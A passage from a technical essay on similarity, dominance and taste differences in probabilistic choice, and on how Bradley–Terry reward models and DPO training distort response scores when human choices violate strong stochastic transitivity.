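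This is also a moderate utility model. The value of an option is the total weight of its aspects, the distance between two options is the total weight of the aspects they don't share, and the function is F(x) = 1/2 + x/2. The improved Paris trip is worth 0.05 more than either alternative, but its distance from plain Paris is 0.05, while its distance from Rome is 2.05.

The same procedure applies to Debreu's menu of three recordings. Suppose Debussy has a weight of 3, the aspects shared by the two Beethoven recordings have a weight of 2, and the differences between those two recordings are negligible. The listener then chooses Debussy with probability 3/5 whether one or both Beethoven recordings are available.

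### Measuring trade-offs

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang specify the distance so that a comparison is easiest when there is no trade-off at all. For options with several attributes, they multiply each difference by the weight of the attribute and then compute

(net difference in value) / (sum of the sizes of all the differences).

Suppose one option scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally weighted attributes, and another scores 3, 15 and 5. The differences are +7, −8 and +4, so the net advantage is 3 and the absolute differences total 19, a ratio of 0.16. An option that scores 3, 14 and 9 is worth as much as the first, but its differences from the second are 0, −1 and +4, so the ratio is 0.6. When one option dominates the other, no differences cancel and the ratio reaches its maximum of 1.

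For pairs, elimination by aspects is a special case of this model. If we treat every advantage as an unshared aspect, the two ratios are identical, and the probability rises linearly with the ratio from 1/2 to 1. Shubatt and Yang also allow a nonlinear relationship and some errors even when one option dominates.

They measure the distance between two lotteries by ordering each lottery's prizes from worst to best and adding up the differences in utility at every percentile. For payments over time, they compare the total each option has paid out by each date.

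The choice of distance affects how a model treats dominance. Shubatt and Yang compare two options, (4, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 3), with a third, (0, 0, 0). Both are worth 4 more than the third option, but only (4, 0, 0) dominates it. With straight-line distance and a normal F, (4, 0, 0) beats the third option 84 percent of the time and (−1, 2, 3) beats it 86 percent of the time. In terms of wandering weights, this happens because the weight on the first attribute is sometimes negative, and (4, 0, 0) scores zero on the other two. This is a plausible account of a group that disagrees about whether an attribute is good, but not of people choosing between larger and smaller amounts of money.

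Shubatt and Yang tested their measure on three sets of choices. In one, participants chose between phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so one plan was objectively cheaper. They picked the more expensive plan about 5 percent of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and about five times as often when the ratio was lowest. By design, the cheaper plan saved one of only two amounts, so the size of the saving can't explain the increase.

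The other two sets covered 1,097 choices between dated payments and nearly 10,000 choices between lotteries. In both, error rates also rose as the ratio fell, but these results are harder to interpret. What counts as an error depends on the time or risk preferences estimated from the choices. A very low ratio can also mean that two options are almost equally good, in which case any model would predict nearly random choice. But the pattern persisted when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value.

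They also compared how much of the variation in choice shares different models explained:

| Choices | Leading rival | Rival | Shubatt and Yang's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | Relative thinking (a difference counts for less when the attribute varies widely) | 34% | 36% |
| Dated payments | Hyperbolic discounting | 79% | 89% |
| Lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 59% | 72% |

The competing models all used the same logistic noise for every pair, so the comparison is good evidence that noise varies between pairs, but it doesn't show that this distance is better than others. For phone plans, the relative thinking model alone did almost as well, and the two models combined explained 42 percent, so each seems to capture something the other doesn't.

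### When similarity changes the values

In all these models, similarity makes an existing difference easier to see. Mellers and Biagini's contrast-weighting model, from the same 1994 article as their reanalysis, works differently: similarity on one attribute makes differences on the other attribute count for more. For gambles that offer a prize x with probability p, Rieskamp and colleagues give the formula

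P(a,b) = J[ u(x_a)^α × s(p_a)^β − u(x_b)^α × s(p_b)^β ],

where J is an increasing function such as the logistic curve, u is the utility of the prize and s is the subjective probability of winning. The exponent α gets smaller as the probabilities move further apart, and β gets smaller as the prizes do.

If we use plain dollar amounts and probabilities and set both exponents to 1, a 5 percent chance of $17.50 scores 0.875 and a 9 percent chance of $9.70 scores 0.873. The probabilities are similar, however, so α, the exponent on the dollar amount, should be larger. With α = 1.2, the scores are 1.55 and 1.38, a clear lead for the $17.50 gamble. In the experiment, participants chose it 72 percent of the time. The probabilities are further apart when the $9.70 gamble is paired with a 29 percent chance of $3. If α falls back to 1 for this pair, the two gambles nearly tie, and participants split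 51 to 49 between them.

In the contrast-weighting model, the value of a gamble depends on its opponent, so the distance between two gambles can change which one is chosen more often. The model can therefore produce cycles. For example, α could be 3 for Tversky's gambles that are one step apart and 1 for those four steps apart, with β always equal to 1. The gamble with the larger prize then wins every one-step comparison, but gamble e, which has the best chance of winning, beats gamble a, which has the largest prize. Halff's formula can't produce this cycle with any values and distances, because under it the distance between two options never changes which one is chosen more often.

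This flexibility makes the contrast-weighting model's predictions weaker. The model guarantees none of the three transitivity rules, and what it rules out depends on how quickly the exponents are allowed to change.

Claudia González-Vallejo's 2002 stochastic difference model also compares options one attribute at a time, but it uses proportional differences. The chooser subtracts the proportional disadvantage in the chance of winning from the proportional advantage in the prize, and takes the larger prize if the result exceeds a personal threshold plus some noise. Rieskamp and colleagues list it among the models that can explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but it doesn't fit their own example. When two gambles have the same average payout, the proportional differences cancel, so the larger prize should be chosen equally often in all three pairs. The actual shares were 41,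 72 and 49 percent, a spread that sampling error is unlikely to explain, although the shares were converted from ratings.

### What choices alone cannot identify

If a beats b 84 percent of the time and F is normal, the ratio of the gap to the distance is about 1. Both could be 1, or both could be 0.1. A large share may therefore mean that a is much better, or that a is slightly better and easy to compare with b. We can't tell which from choices between a and b.

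The function F is also uncertain. The dissimilar rectangle is 2.4 times as far away as the similar one with the normal curve, but 2.1 times with the straight line from elimination by aspects. Both figures assume that value is area. Choices between tied options give no information about distance, because a gap of zero gives a probability of 1/2 at any distance. Only the triangle inequality therefore constrains the distance between the two smaller rectangles. With the normal curve, that distance could be anything from 1.4 to 3.4 times the distance between the similar pair.

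He and Natenzon show that majority choices reveal which options have higher values, and that a violation of the strong rule reveals which of two pairs is further apart. Suppose a beats b more often than it beats c, although b is at least as good as c. The difference in value between a and c is at least as large as that between a and b, so a can beat c less often only if a and c are further apart. The child's choices therefore reveal that the two bicycles are closer to each other than the better bicycle is to the pony.

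This makes the explanation somewhat circular, since any violation that satisfies the moderate rule can be attributed to distance after the fact. Testing it requires an independent measure of similarity. He and Natenzon report one such check using the Caltech and frog experiments. The pairs inferred to be closer from the choices are also closer on the measured attributes, which are prize and probability for the gambles and speed and attractiveness for the calls. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only three comparisons of distance, and Soltani and colleagues had deliberately placed two of the gambles near a third.

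With stronger assumptions, more of a model can be identified from choices. Shubatt and Yang prove that when there are at least three attributes, choices over the full range of options uniquely determine their model's function and relative weights. But the proof assumes that value is a weighted sum of the attributes and that the model uses the right measure of distance between options.

### Where the models fail

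Reliable cycles, such as those of Tversky's third participant, rule out every moderate utility model. However, these models can fit some choices that changing but consistent preferences could never produce. In a six-option example by He and Natenzon, the chooser would have to hold each of three preferences close to half the time, while other choices, which never vary, make it impossible to hold any two of them at once. The probabilities of the three preferences should therefore add up to at most 1, but they add up to nearly 1.5.

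Elimination by aspects predicts that nobody ever picks a dominated option. Shubatt and Yang's model allows for errors, but it predicts the same error rate for every pair in which one option dominates the other, because its ratio is always 1 for such pairs. The students Birnbaum tested, however, chose the dominated gamble much more often in some pairs than in others.

The gambles with hidden dominance are harder still to explain, because splitting the outcomes into matching columns changed people's choices without changing the chances or prizes. Any model that computes value and distance from the chances and prizes alone must predict the same choices in both versions. For a model to explain the difference, its distance would have to depend on how people see the options, which is affected by how the experimenter lists them.

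Diederich and Busemeyer's finding about correlated payoffs also contradicts the lottery version of Shubatt and Yang's measure, which treats each lottery separately and doesn't account for whether the two pay well at the same time. The correlated probit model can explain the finding, because payoffs that rise and fall together reduce the standard deviation of the difference. Shubatt and Yang suggest an extension that might also explain it, in which each state of the world counts as an attribute. An action that is better overall but worse in some states would then involve a trade-off, and the ratio would fall below 1.

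## Whether pooling people with different tastes explains the violations

Moderate utility models explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity by allowing some pairs to be harder to compare than others. But most published choice shares come from groups, and a simpler explanation for groups is that people want different things, with nobody finding any pair especially hard to compare. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) works out which pooled choices this could explain.

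In the imaginary town where half the children always want a pony and the other half always want a bicycle, differences in taste alone violate strong stochastic transitivity. Si asks how much of the evidence against it could have the same cause.

### Three snacks and 31 people

Si's main example comes from an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018, in which 31 people chose between snacks:

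- 83.9 percent (26 people) chose KitKat over M&M's.
- 58.1 percent (18 people) chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks.
- 61.3 percent (19 people) chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks.

The strong rule requires the last share to be at least 83.9 percent. A moderate utility model would attribute the shortfall to distance: KitKat is harder to compare with Fruit Snacks than with another chocolate snack. But Si gives a population that produces the same shares although everyone in it has a fixed ranking and never hesitates. Converted from percentages into people, it looks like this:

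| Ranking, best first | People | KitKat over M&M's | M&M's over Fruit Snacks | KitKat over Fruit Snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 26 | 18 | 19 |

These people disagree about chocolate and fruit, but most of them prefer KitKat to M&M's. The disagreement splits their votes when they compare a chocolate snack with Fruit Snacks, but hardly matters when they compare two chocolate snacks. Differences in taste can therefore produce a pattern that closely resembles the similarity effect.

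Pooling people with different tastes can also produce cycles. In the same experiment, 18 of the 31 people chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 18 chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 18 chose Reese's over M&M's. These shares break even weak stochastic transitivity, so no model of a single typical chooser with one value per snack can fit them, whatever the distances between snacks. Three equal groups could produce them if each group's ranking started at a different point in the cycle and everyone took the preferred snack about 74 percent of the time. Si gives 87 percent for that rate, which would make each share 62 percent instead of 58. The cycle may be due to chance, since 18 out of 31 is within one standard error of an even split.

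### What a mixture can produce

Nobody could check every possible population against the data one by one. Si instead starts from the choice probabilities that a single person who obeys the strong rule could have, and works out every average of them. For three options, the averages are exactly the shares that satisfy

1 ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2.

If a person has a fixed ranking, either one or two of these statements are true: a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. If all three were true, the ranking would contain a cycle, and if all three were false, it would contain a cycle in the other direction. The sum of the three shares is the average number of true statements per person, so it must lie between 1 and 2. The same limits hold for people who choose with some randomness but obey the strong rule.

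This is another way of writing the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used for one person whose ranking changes. With up to five options, checking every triple is enough. McCausland and Marley (2014), in *Bayesian inference and model comparison for random choice structures*, credit this result to a 1980 proof by Dridi.

Suppose a beats b 90 percent of the time, b beats c 90 percent of the time, and a beats c only 60 percent of the time. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds 2, so mixing can't be the whole explanation. Nor can it fully explain the second advisor's choices of meeting place, where the last figure is 70 percent instead of 60. One possible explanation is that a and c are hard to compare. Si also proves a result which implies that, if people differ in taste but agree on which pairs are harder to compare, a and c must be the hardest pair for these percentages.

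Some shares require both explanations. If 65 percent choose a over b, 65 percent choose b over c, and only 10 percent choose a over c, the majorities form a cycle and the sum is again 2.2. Si reproduces these shares with two groups of equal size that have different tastes and that both find some pairs harder to compare than others.

A triple that obeys the moderate rule always stays within the limits. Si shows that the same holds for four and five options, where people who obey the strong rule can produce any pooled choices that people who obey the moderate rule can. So pooled choices among five or fewer options can never prove that a moderate utility model's distances are necessary, though choices among six or more sometimes can.

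The classic triples are all within the limits. In the table, a, b and c are the options, in the order the strong rule uses.

| | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | P(c,a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.68 |
| Gambles of Mellers and colleagues (converted ratings) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.80 |
| Frog calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.78 |
| Caltech gambles, with l+ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.67 |
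| Caltech gambles, with l− | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.79 |
| Savage's child | 1 | 0.50 | at most 0.50 | at most 2 |

The entry for Savage's child holds as long as the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least half the time. The gambles of Mellers and colleagues also pass, even though they break the moderate rule. So none of these triples alone rules out a mixture of people who each obey the strong rule.

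Passing the test shows only that some population could produce the data, and that population may be implausible. If every inmate in Tversky and Russo's experiment had a fixed opinion about each pair of rectangles, a third of them would have to judge the dissimilar rectangle larger than the largest one every time. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many inmates were unsure.

A mixture of fixed rankings is also a less natural explanation for the Caltech students' choices, because the gambles l and h were tuned individually to remove differences between students in how they ranked the two on average. But the tuning was approximate, so some differences remained.

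### The snack and image data

Si applied the test to two complete data sets. In Clithero's experiment, each of the 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks, which gives 136 choices per person and 680 triples.

The other data set comes from a 2018 study by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues. Online workers saw a reference image with two versions of it and picked the version that looked more like the reference. Each of the 40 reference images had 15 distorted versions, and the comparisons also included the undistorted image. This made 4,800 pairs with 40 answers each. Prashnani and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to give each version a single score.

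The table shows how often sets of three and five options break each condition. The last two rows are for random data, in which every combination of choice shares is equally likely.

| | Strong rule | Moderate rule | Weak rule | Mixture of people who obey the strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, sets of three | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Images, sets of three | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
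| Snacks, sets of five | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images, sets of five | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Random data, sets of three | 75% | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Random data, sets of five | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

Differences in taste could therefore account for every set of up to five snacks and almost every set of images. For the images, a difference in taste means a difference in perception, since one person may be more bothered by blur and another by noise.

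Si also tested whether sampling error could explain the few sets of images that don't fit a mixture. She used half of the answers to find such sets and the other half to test them. The test rejected the mixture for one of 22,400 sets of three and 66 of 174,720 sets of five. But the half used for testing had only 20 answers per pair, so the sum for a triple has a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, and the test would usually miss a true sum of 2.1.

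The percentages in the table come from counting violations directly, which McCausland and Marley warn ignores sampling error. The snack and image data have only 31 and 40 choices per pair, so part of their 41.8 and 29.8 percent violation rates may be due to sampling error rather than taste or difficulty.

### Does the mixture fit because it allows too much?

An explanation can fit well simply because it permits almost any data, so Si compared the mixture with the weak rule, which describes a single typical chooser and lets any pair be as hard to compare as needed to fit the data. Random sets of three satisfy the weak rule 75 percent of the time and the mixture condition 67 percent of the time. For sets of five, this falls to 11.7 and 4.8 percent. The mixture excludes more random data than the weak rule does, yet fits more of the real data. Si concludes that differences in taste explain both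 data sets better than differences in how hard the pairs are to compare.

The moderate rule is harder for the mixture to beat. It excludes more random data than the mixture does, and most explanations based on similarity or dominance assume it. We can score both by how much more often random data break them than real data do. For sets of three, the moderate rule scores higher, with 39 percentage points against the mixture's 33 for snacks and 47 against 33 for images. For sets of five, the mixture scores higher, with 95 points against the moderate rule's 42 for snacks and 95 against 75 for images.

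Even in that comparison, sampling error favors the mixture explanation. When three options are equally good, chance alone often makes the majorities form a cycle, which breaks both the weak and the moderate rule. The sum of the three shares, however, stays near 1.5, the middle of the range that the mixture allows. Comparing the results with random data in which every combination of shares is equally likely doesn't correct for this, because real options are often close in value. Si notes that researchers still lack a suitable statistical test for the transitivity rules themselves, so she could not compare the explanations after allowing for sampling error.

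Clithero's design also made the mixture hard to reject. Everyone answered every question once, so people whose answers formed no cycles automatically fit a mixture of fixed rankings. The sum for a triple can exceed 2 only if people whose own answers form a cycle in one direction outnumber those for whom just one of the three statements is true. The absence of violations therefore shows that such cycles were not very common, but not whether people found some snacks harder to compare than others.

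Finally, Si examined sets of at most five options. For sets of this size, any population that obeys the moderate rule passes the test. So even if everyone had the same tastes and distance alone caused the violations, the mixture would still fit, apart from sampling error. Because both explanations predict a good fit, finding one isn't evidence for either over the other.

### Evidence that can separate taste from difficulty

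A separate task in Clithero's experiment provides better evidence about taste. Participants said whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar, and answered ten times for each snack. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people gave the same answer to each question all ten times:

| Prefers Fruit Snacks to 3 Musketeers | Prefers M&M's to 3 Musketeers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 9 |
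| Never | Always | 6 |
| Always | Always | 7 |
| Never | Never | 4 |

Nine people therefore ranked Fruit Snacks first, the 3 Musketeers bar second and M&M's third, and six had the opposite order. Si's statistical test also rejects the hypothesis that everyone had the same preferences (p < 0.001). People clearly disagreed, as her explanation requires. But because the task compared every snack with the same bar, it can't show whether any individual broke the strong rule.

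Tasks with right answers remove differences in taste. Si describes how Enke and Shubatt did this in 2023 by asking people which of two lotteries had the higher average payout, instead of which they would choose. Shubatt and Yang's phone plans also had a right answer, and people still made more mistakes when the trade-offs were stronger. So some choices of this kind really are harder than others. We can't tell from this how much difficulty contributed to the classic violations, where people also differed in what they wanted.

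Repeated choices by the same person can show whether individuals violate strong stochastic transitivity, and such data provide evidence both for and against pooling as the explanation. In the experiment with hidden dominance, Birnbaum and colleagues traced most of the violation to two groups of people with different but consistent preference orders.

By contrast, Tversky's third participant, whom Tversky had selected as likely to choose in cycles, broke the rule without any pooling. His choice shares across the three pairings of gambles a, d and e add up to 2.35, above the limit of 2.

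Mellers and colleagues have individual data that bear more directly on similarity. In their example with gambles i, j and k, about half the students individually showed the pattern that breaks the strong rule, and pooling can't create a pattern within one student's answers. But the students gave ratings of how strongly they preferred one gamble to another, not frequencies of choice, and one person's ratings are noisy.

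Sums above 2 seem to be rare in individual data. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's results along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that violations of the mixture condition were no more common than expected from a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They take this as evidence that preferences are transitive at any given moment. But a person whose ranking changes can break even the weak rule, as the advisor with three teaching buildings does, so this finding isn't evidence for the strong rule.

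Changes in one person's rankings aren't really a rival explanation to similarity. He and Natenzon point out that the correlated probit, nested logit and elimination-by-aspects models are both moderate utility models and random utility models, so they describe a chooser whose ranking varies at random. That variation is then why similar options, such as the two trips to Paris, are easy to compare. The two explanations compete only when rankings vary between people, each of whom would obey strong stochastic transitivity if tested alone.

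McCausland and Marley analysed data from an earlier experiment one participant at a time. They found support for the idea that each person chooses from a changing set of rankings, but strong evidence against a condition that must hold if the values of different options fluctuate independently. Under this condition, someone who picks tea over coffee 60 percent of the time and tea over juice 60 percent of the time must pick tea from all three at least 36 percent of the time. Luce's rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to larger menus, always satisfies it. Pooling can't explain the failure, since the analysis treats each person separately. But the condition concerns menus of three or more options, so its failure doesn't show that these people broke the strong rule when choosing between two options.

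People may also differ in how their choices vary. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, reanalysed seven earlier experiments and ran a new one with time pressure. They compared several models for each participant and found that most people were transitive, but that different people fitted different probabilistic versions of transitivity. Each person's type was largely stable across situations. A pooled sample may therefore include both people who satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and people who violate it, even if they all have consistent preferences.

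## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such choices

A reward model gives each response one score. If people's choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, no scores can reproduce them exactly, so training finds the scores that come closest. Those scores depend on how the developer measures closeness and on which pairs people compared.

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the same scores from the same choice shares, whether the violations of strong stochastic transitivity come from similarity, dominance or differences in taste. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or a passing error of judgement.

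### How the fit works

Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose people compare x with y n(x,y) times and choose x in w(x,y) of them. If we raise x's score slightly, the logarithm of the likelihood changes at the rate

sum over all opponents y of [ w(x,y) − n(x,y) × P(x,y) ],

where P(x,y) is the probability from the Bradley–Terry formula. At the maximum this rate is zero for every option, so each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this condition back to Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry found it again independently.

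The condition applies only to totals, so the model can predict too few wins against one opponent as long as it predicts too many against another.

If people compare every pair equally often, the totals also determine the order of the scores. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it must have a higher average win rate. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry reward models rank responses by it when annotators compare randomly chosen pairs.

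Many developers add a penalty for large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with this penalty, a response's observed win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a small multiple of its score. The penalty shrinks the gaps between scores but doesn't change their order.

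### Three responses

Suppose A, B and C are answers to the same prompt, and people choose between them as the Michigan inmates chose between rectangles. B and C are equally good, and A is better than both. B resembles A, perhaps because A is B with one mistake corrected, while C takes a different approach. Because the choice shares come from the rectangles, the example shows what the model would do with such choices, not how people judge AI responses.

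| | People's choices | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit if nobody compares B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| A over C | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| B over C | 50% | 43% | 26% |

B wins 15 percent of the time against A and 50 percent against C, which averages 32.5 percent if each pair is compared equally often. C averages 41.5 percent. The model therefore scores C higher than B and predicts that C beats B 57 percent of the time, although people choose evenly between them.

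In the last column, the model fits both observed pairs perfectly. The odds are 5.67 for A over B and 2.03 for A over C, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives odds of 5.67/2.03, or about 2.8, for C over B. The model therefore predicts that C beats B 74 percent of the time. This prediction is wrong, but the error can't be detected from the data because they include no comparisons between B and C.

Now suppose B is slightly better than C, and people choose it over C 52 percent of the time. These choices still obey the weak and moderate rules, with A first, B second and C third. But B's average win rate is 33.5 percent and C's is 40.5 percent, so the model still scores C above B. B would have to beat C more than 59 percent of the time to score higher.

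Similarity makes an option lose more often to a slightly better one and win more often against a slightly worse one, so it can help an option as well as hurt it. The Caltech gambles show both effects. If we treat l and h as tied and assume equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to l, h and the gamble that dominates l predicts that h beats l 57 percent of the time. When we replace the dominating gamble with the one that l dominates, the model predicts that l beats h 61 percent of the time. With all four gambles in the data, l and h have average win rates of 50 and 46 percent, so most of the distortion cancels out. Reward models are therefore most at risk of this distortion when the responses similar to a given response are mostly better than it, or mostly worse.

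Putting C above B is a mistake if every annotator is trying to judge the same quality and finds A and C hard to compare. It may not be a mistake if annotators want different things, because a third of them may really prefer C to A, while only 15 percent prefer B to A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses with broad appeal over those that win particular comparisons, and some people would defend that as a way to settle disagreements.

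### Which pairs people compare

When choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it doesn't matter much which pairs people compare, as long as the comparisons connect all the options. A poor selection makes the scores less precise, but with enough data they still converge to the right values. If the choices don't follow the formula, the selection changes the values themselves. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit then minimises a weighted average of the errors on individual pairs, in which each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. (They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives a low probability to something that often happens.)

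The example with B at 52 percent shows how much this can matter, even with unlimited data:

| How often people compare B with C, relative to each of the other pairs | Predicted share choosing B over C |
|---|---|
| Never | 26% |
| Equally often | 45% |
| 4.5 times as often | 50% |
| 10 times as often | 51% |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. A developer who collected many comparisons of B with C would conclude that B is better, and one who collected few would conclude the opposite.

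*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry ranking can also differ from the ranking by average win rate when people compare some pairs more often than others. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs are never compared, the two rankings can differ even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because options that faced weak opponents have higher win rates than they would have against the full set of options.

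Near-copies have a similar effect. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and each version adds another opponent. Suppose we add a copy of A, which also beats B 85 percent of the time and C 67 percent of the time, and again compare all pairs equally often. B now has to beat C more than 68 percent of the time to get the higher score. The moderate rule doesn't allow a share that high in this example, so C scores higher than B whenever the choices follow the rule. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores the standard method produces, and they propose giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours.

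Pukdee and colleagues show that if developers draw the preferred response from one source and the rejected response independently from another, a Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting probabilities exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. This result doesn't cover pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other, because the two aren't independent. We would also expect similarity to matter most in these pairs.

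### From scores to a trained policy

After fitting the reward model, developers usually train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible policy, then, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

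(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The size of the gaps between scores therefore affects the result.

Suppose annotators compared only A with B and A with C. The score gap for each pair is the logarithm of the odds that they choose A, which is 1.73 for the similar pair and 0.71 for the dissimilar one, although A is better than B and C by the same amount. If the starting model produces each response a third of the time and β is 1, the trained policy produces A 59.9 percent of the time, B 10.6 percent and C 29.5 percent, so C becomes almost three times as common as B even though they are equally good.

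With β at 0.1, C becomes nearly 29,000 times as common as B, but the policy produces A more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the error between B and C hardly matters. It matters more on prompts where the starting model rarely or never produces anything as good as A. Suppose the only two candidates have the scores of B and C from the fit with equal numbers of comparisons and B at 52 percent. With the same β, a policy that started with an even split would produce C almost eight times as often as B, although a small majority prefers B. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that policy training can magnify small errors in the scores in this way.

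The distortion would be larger for dominance. A response that differs from another only in a corrected typo might win 99 percent of the time, which gives a score gap of 4.6. A response that gives much better advice than its rival but takes a different approach might win 70 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.85. The first gap is larger because people are almost certain which response is better, even though it is only slightly better. A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to correct typos than to improve its advice.

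*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method has the same problem because it uses the formula above in reverse. It treats β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability) as a response's score, and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these scores. If nothing restricts the probabilities the policy can assign, the score gaps are again 1.73 and 0.71, and the resulting policy is the same.

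Real policies are more limited, which can cause reversals of a different kind. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the policy has only one adjustable number, and raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training makes the first more likely than the second, even though the second is the best, and the average reward falls. This reversal doesn't depend on similarity, so a reversal in a trained policy doesn't prove that the choices broke the strong rule.

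### Does only the order of the scores matter?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because developers want good responses rather than accurate choice probabilities. If they are right, it doesn't matter that one gap is 1.73 and the other is 0.71.

This works when a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves that choice the same. It doesn't work for the penalised training described above, where doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as halving β, and stretching only some gaps changes the relative probabilities of the responses.

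The gaps between scores also affect how fast the policy improves in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. A reward model that ranks responses less accurately but separates them more can therefore produce faster improvement. The similarity effect might be useful here, since it widens the gaps between similar responses, which a policy often produces.

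Even if only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley–Terry fit gets it wrong when people choose B over C 52 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues measure order consistency by how often the order of the scores agrees with annotators' choices. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the order A, B, C agrees with 68 percent of the choices, while the order the fit produces, A, C, B, agrees with about 67 percent. As an alternative, they propose predicting, for each response separately, whether it will win a randomised comparison. This method would also rank C above B, because C wins 40.5 percent of such comparisons and B wins 33.5 percent.

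Their guarantee that the learned order will be close to the true one doesn't cover this example, because it requires the learned order to agree with more than 85 percent of the annotations, and no order of A, B and C can agree with more than 68 percent. In four numerical illustrations of annotation quality, they calculate that annotators would label between 67 and 84 percent of pairs correctly, so even a perfect reward model would agree with too few annotations to meet the requirement.

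The argument also assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference in quality between two responses, which the similarity effect contradicts. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, because these will tend to differ more in quality and so be easier to judge. But they will also tend to be less similar, which could make them harder to judge. Only an experiment with human annotators could establish which effect is stronger.

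Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting would put B and C in the right order. Halpern and colleagues describe this as common practice and show that it ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none. However, if five annotators each choose B over C with probability 0.52, the majority will favor B only 54 percent of the time, so a close contest needs a very large panel.

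### One pair per prompt

Violations of strong stochastic transitivity require three options, but many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt and one comparison between them, so they cannot contain a violation. Sun and colleagues contrast such datasets, which have half as many comparisons as responses, with public arenas in which people compare whole AI systems. One arena had about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 systems.

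Although this makes violations impossible to observe, the scores can still be wrong. Cattelan notes that separate sets of paired comparisons can be combined only if they share at least one option, and comparisons from different prompts normally share none. A reward model links them through features of the text. It converts each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers and learns how those numbers relate to the score, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

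Similarity between responses can distort how much a reward model credits each feature. Suppose that in half the prompts the two responses are almost identical, except that one is worded more clearly and wins 85 percent of the time. In the other half, the responses take different approaches, and the one with the better approach wins 67 percent of the time. Suppose too that clearer wording and a better approach improve a response by the same amount. The reward model scores each response separately, so it can't account for the first kind of comparison being easier. It would add 1.73 points for clearer wording and only 0.71 for a better approach.

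During policy training, the reward model scores many responses to the same prompt, including pairs unlike any that people compared. This is the case in which B and C are never compared, where the misfit was largest even though the model fitted the observed pairs perfectly. A real reward model might do better or worse, because it uses many features and developers can't easily predict how it will generalise.

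### The case for a simple model

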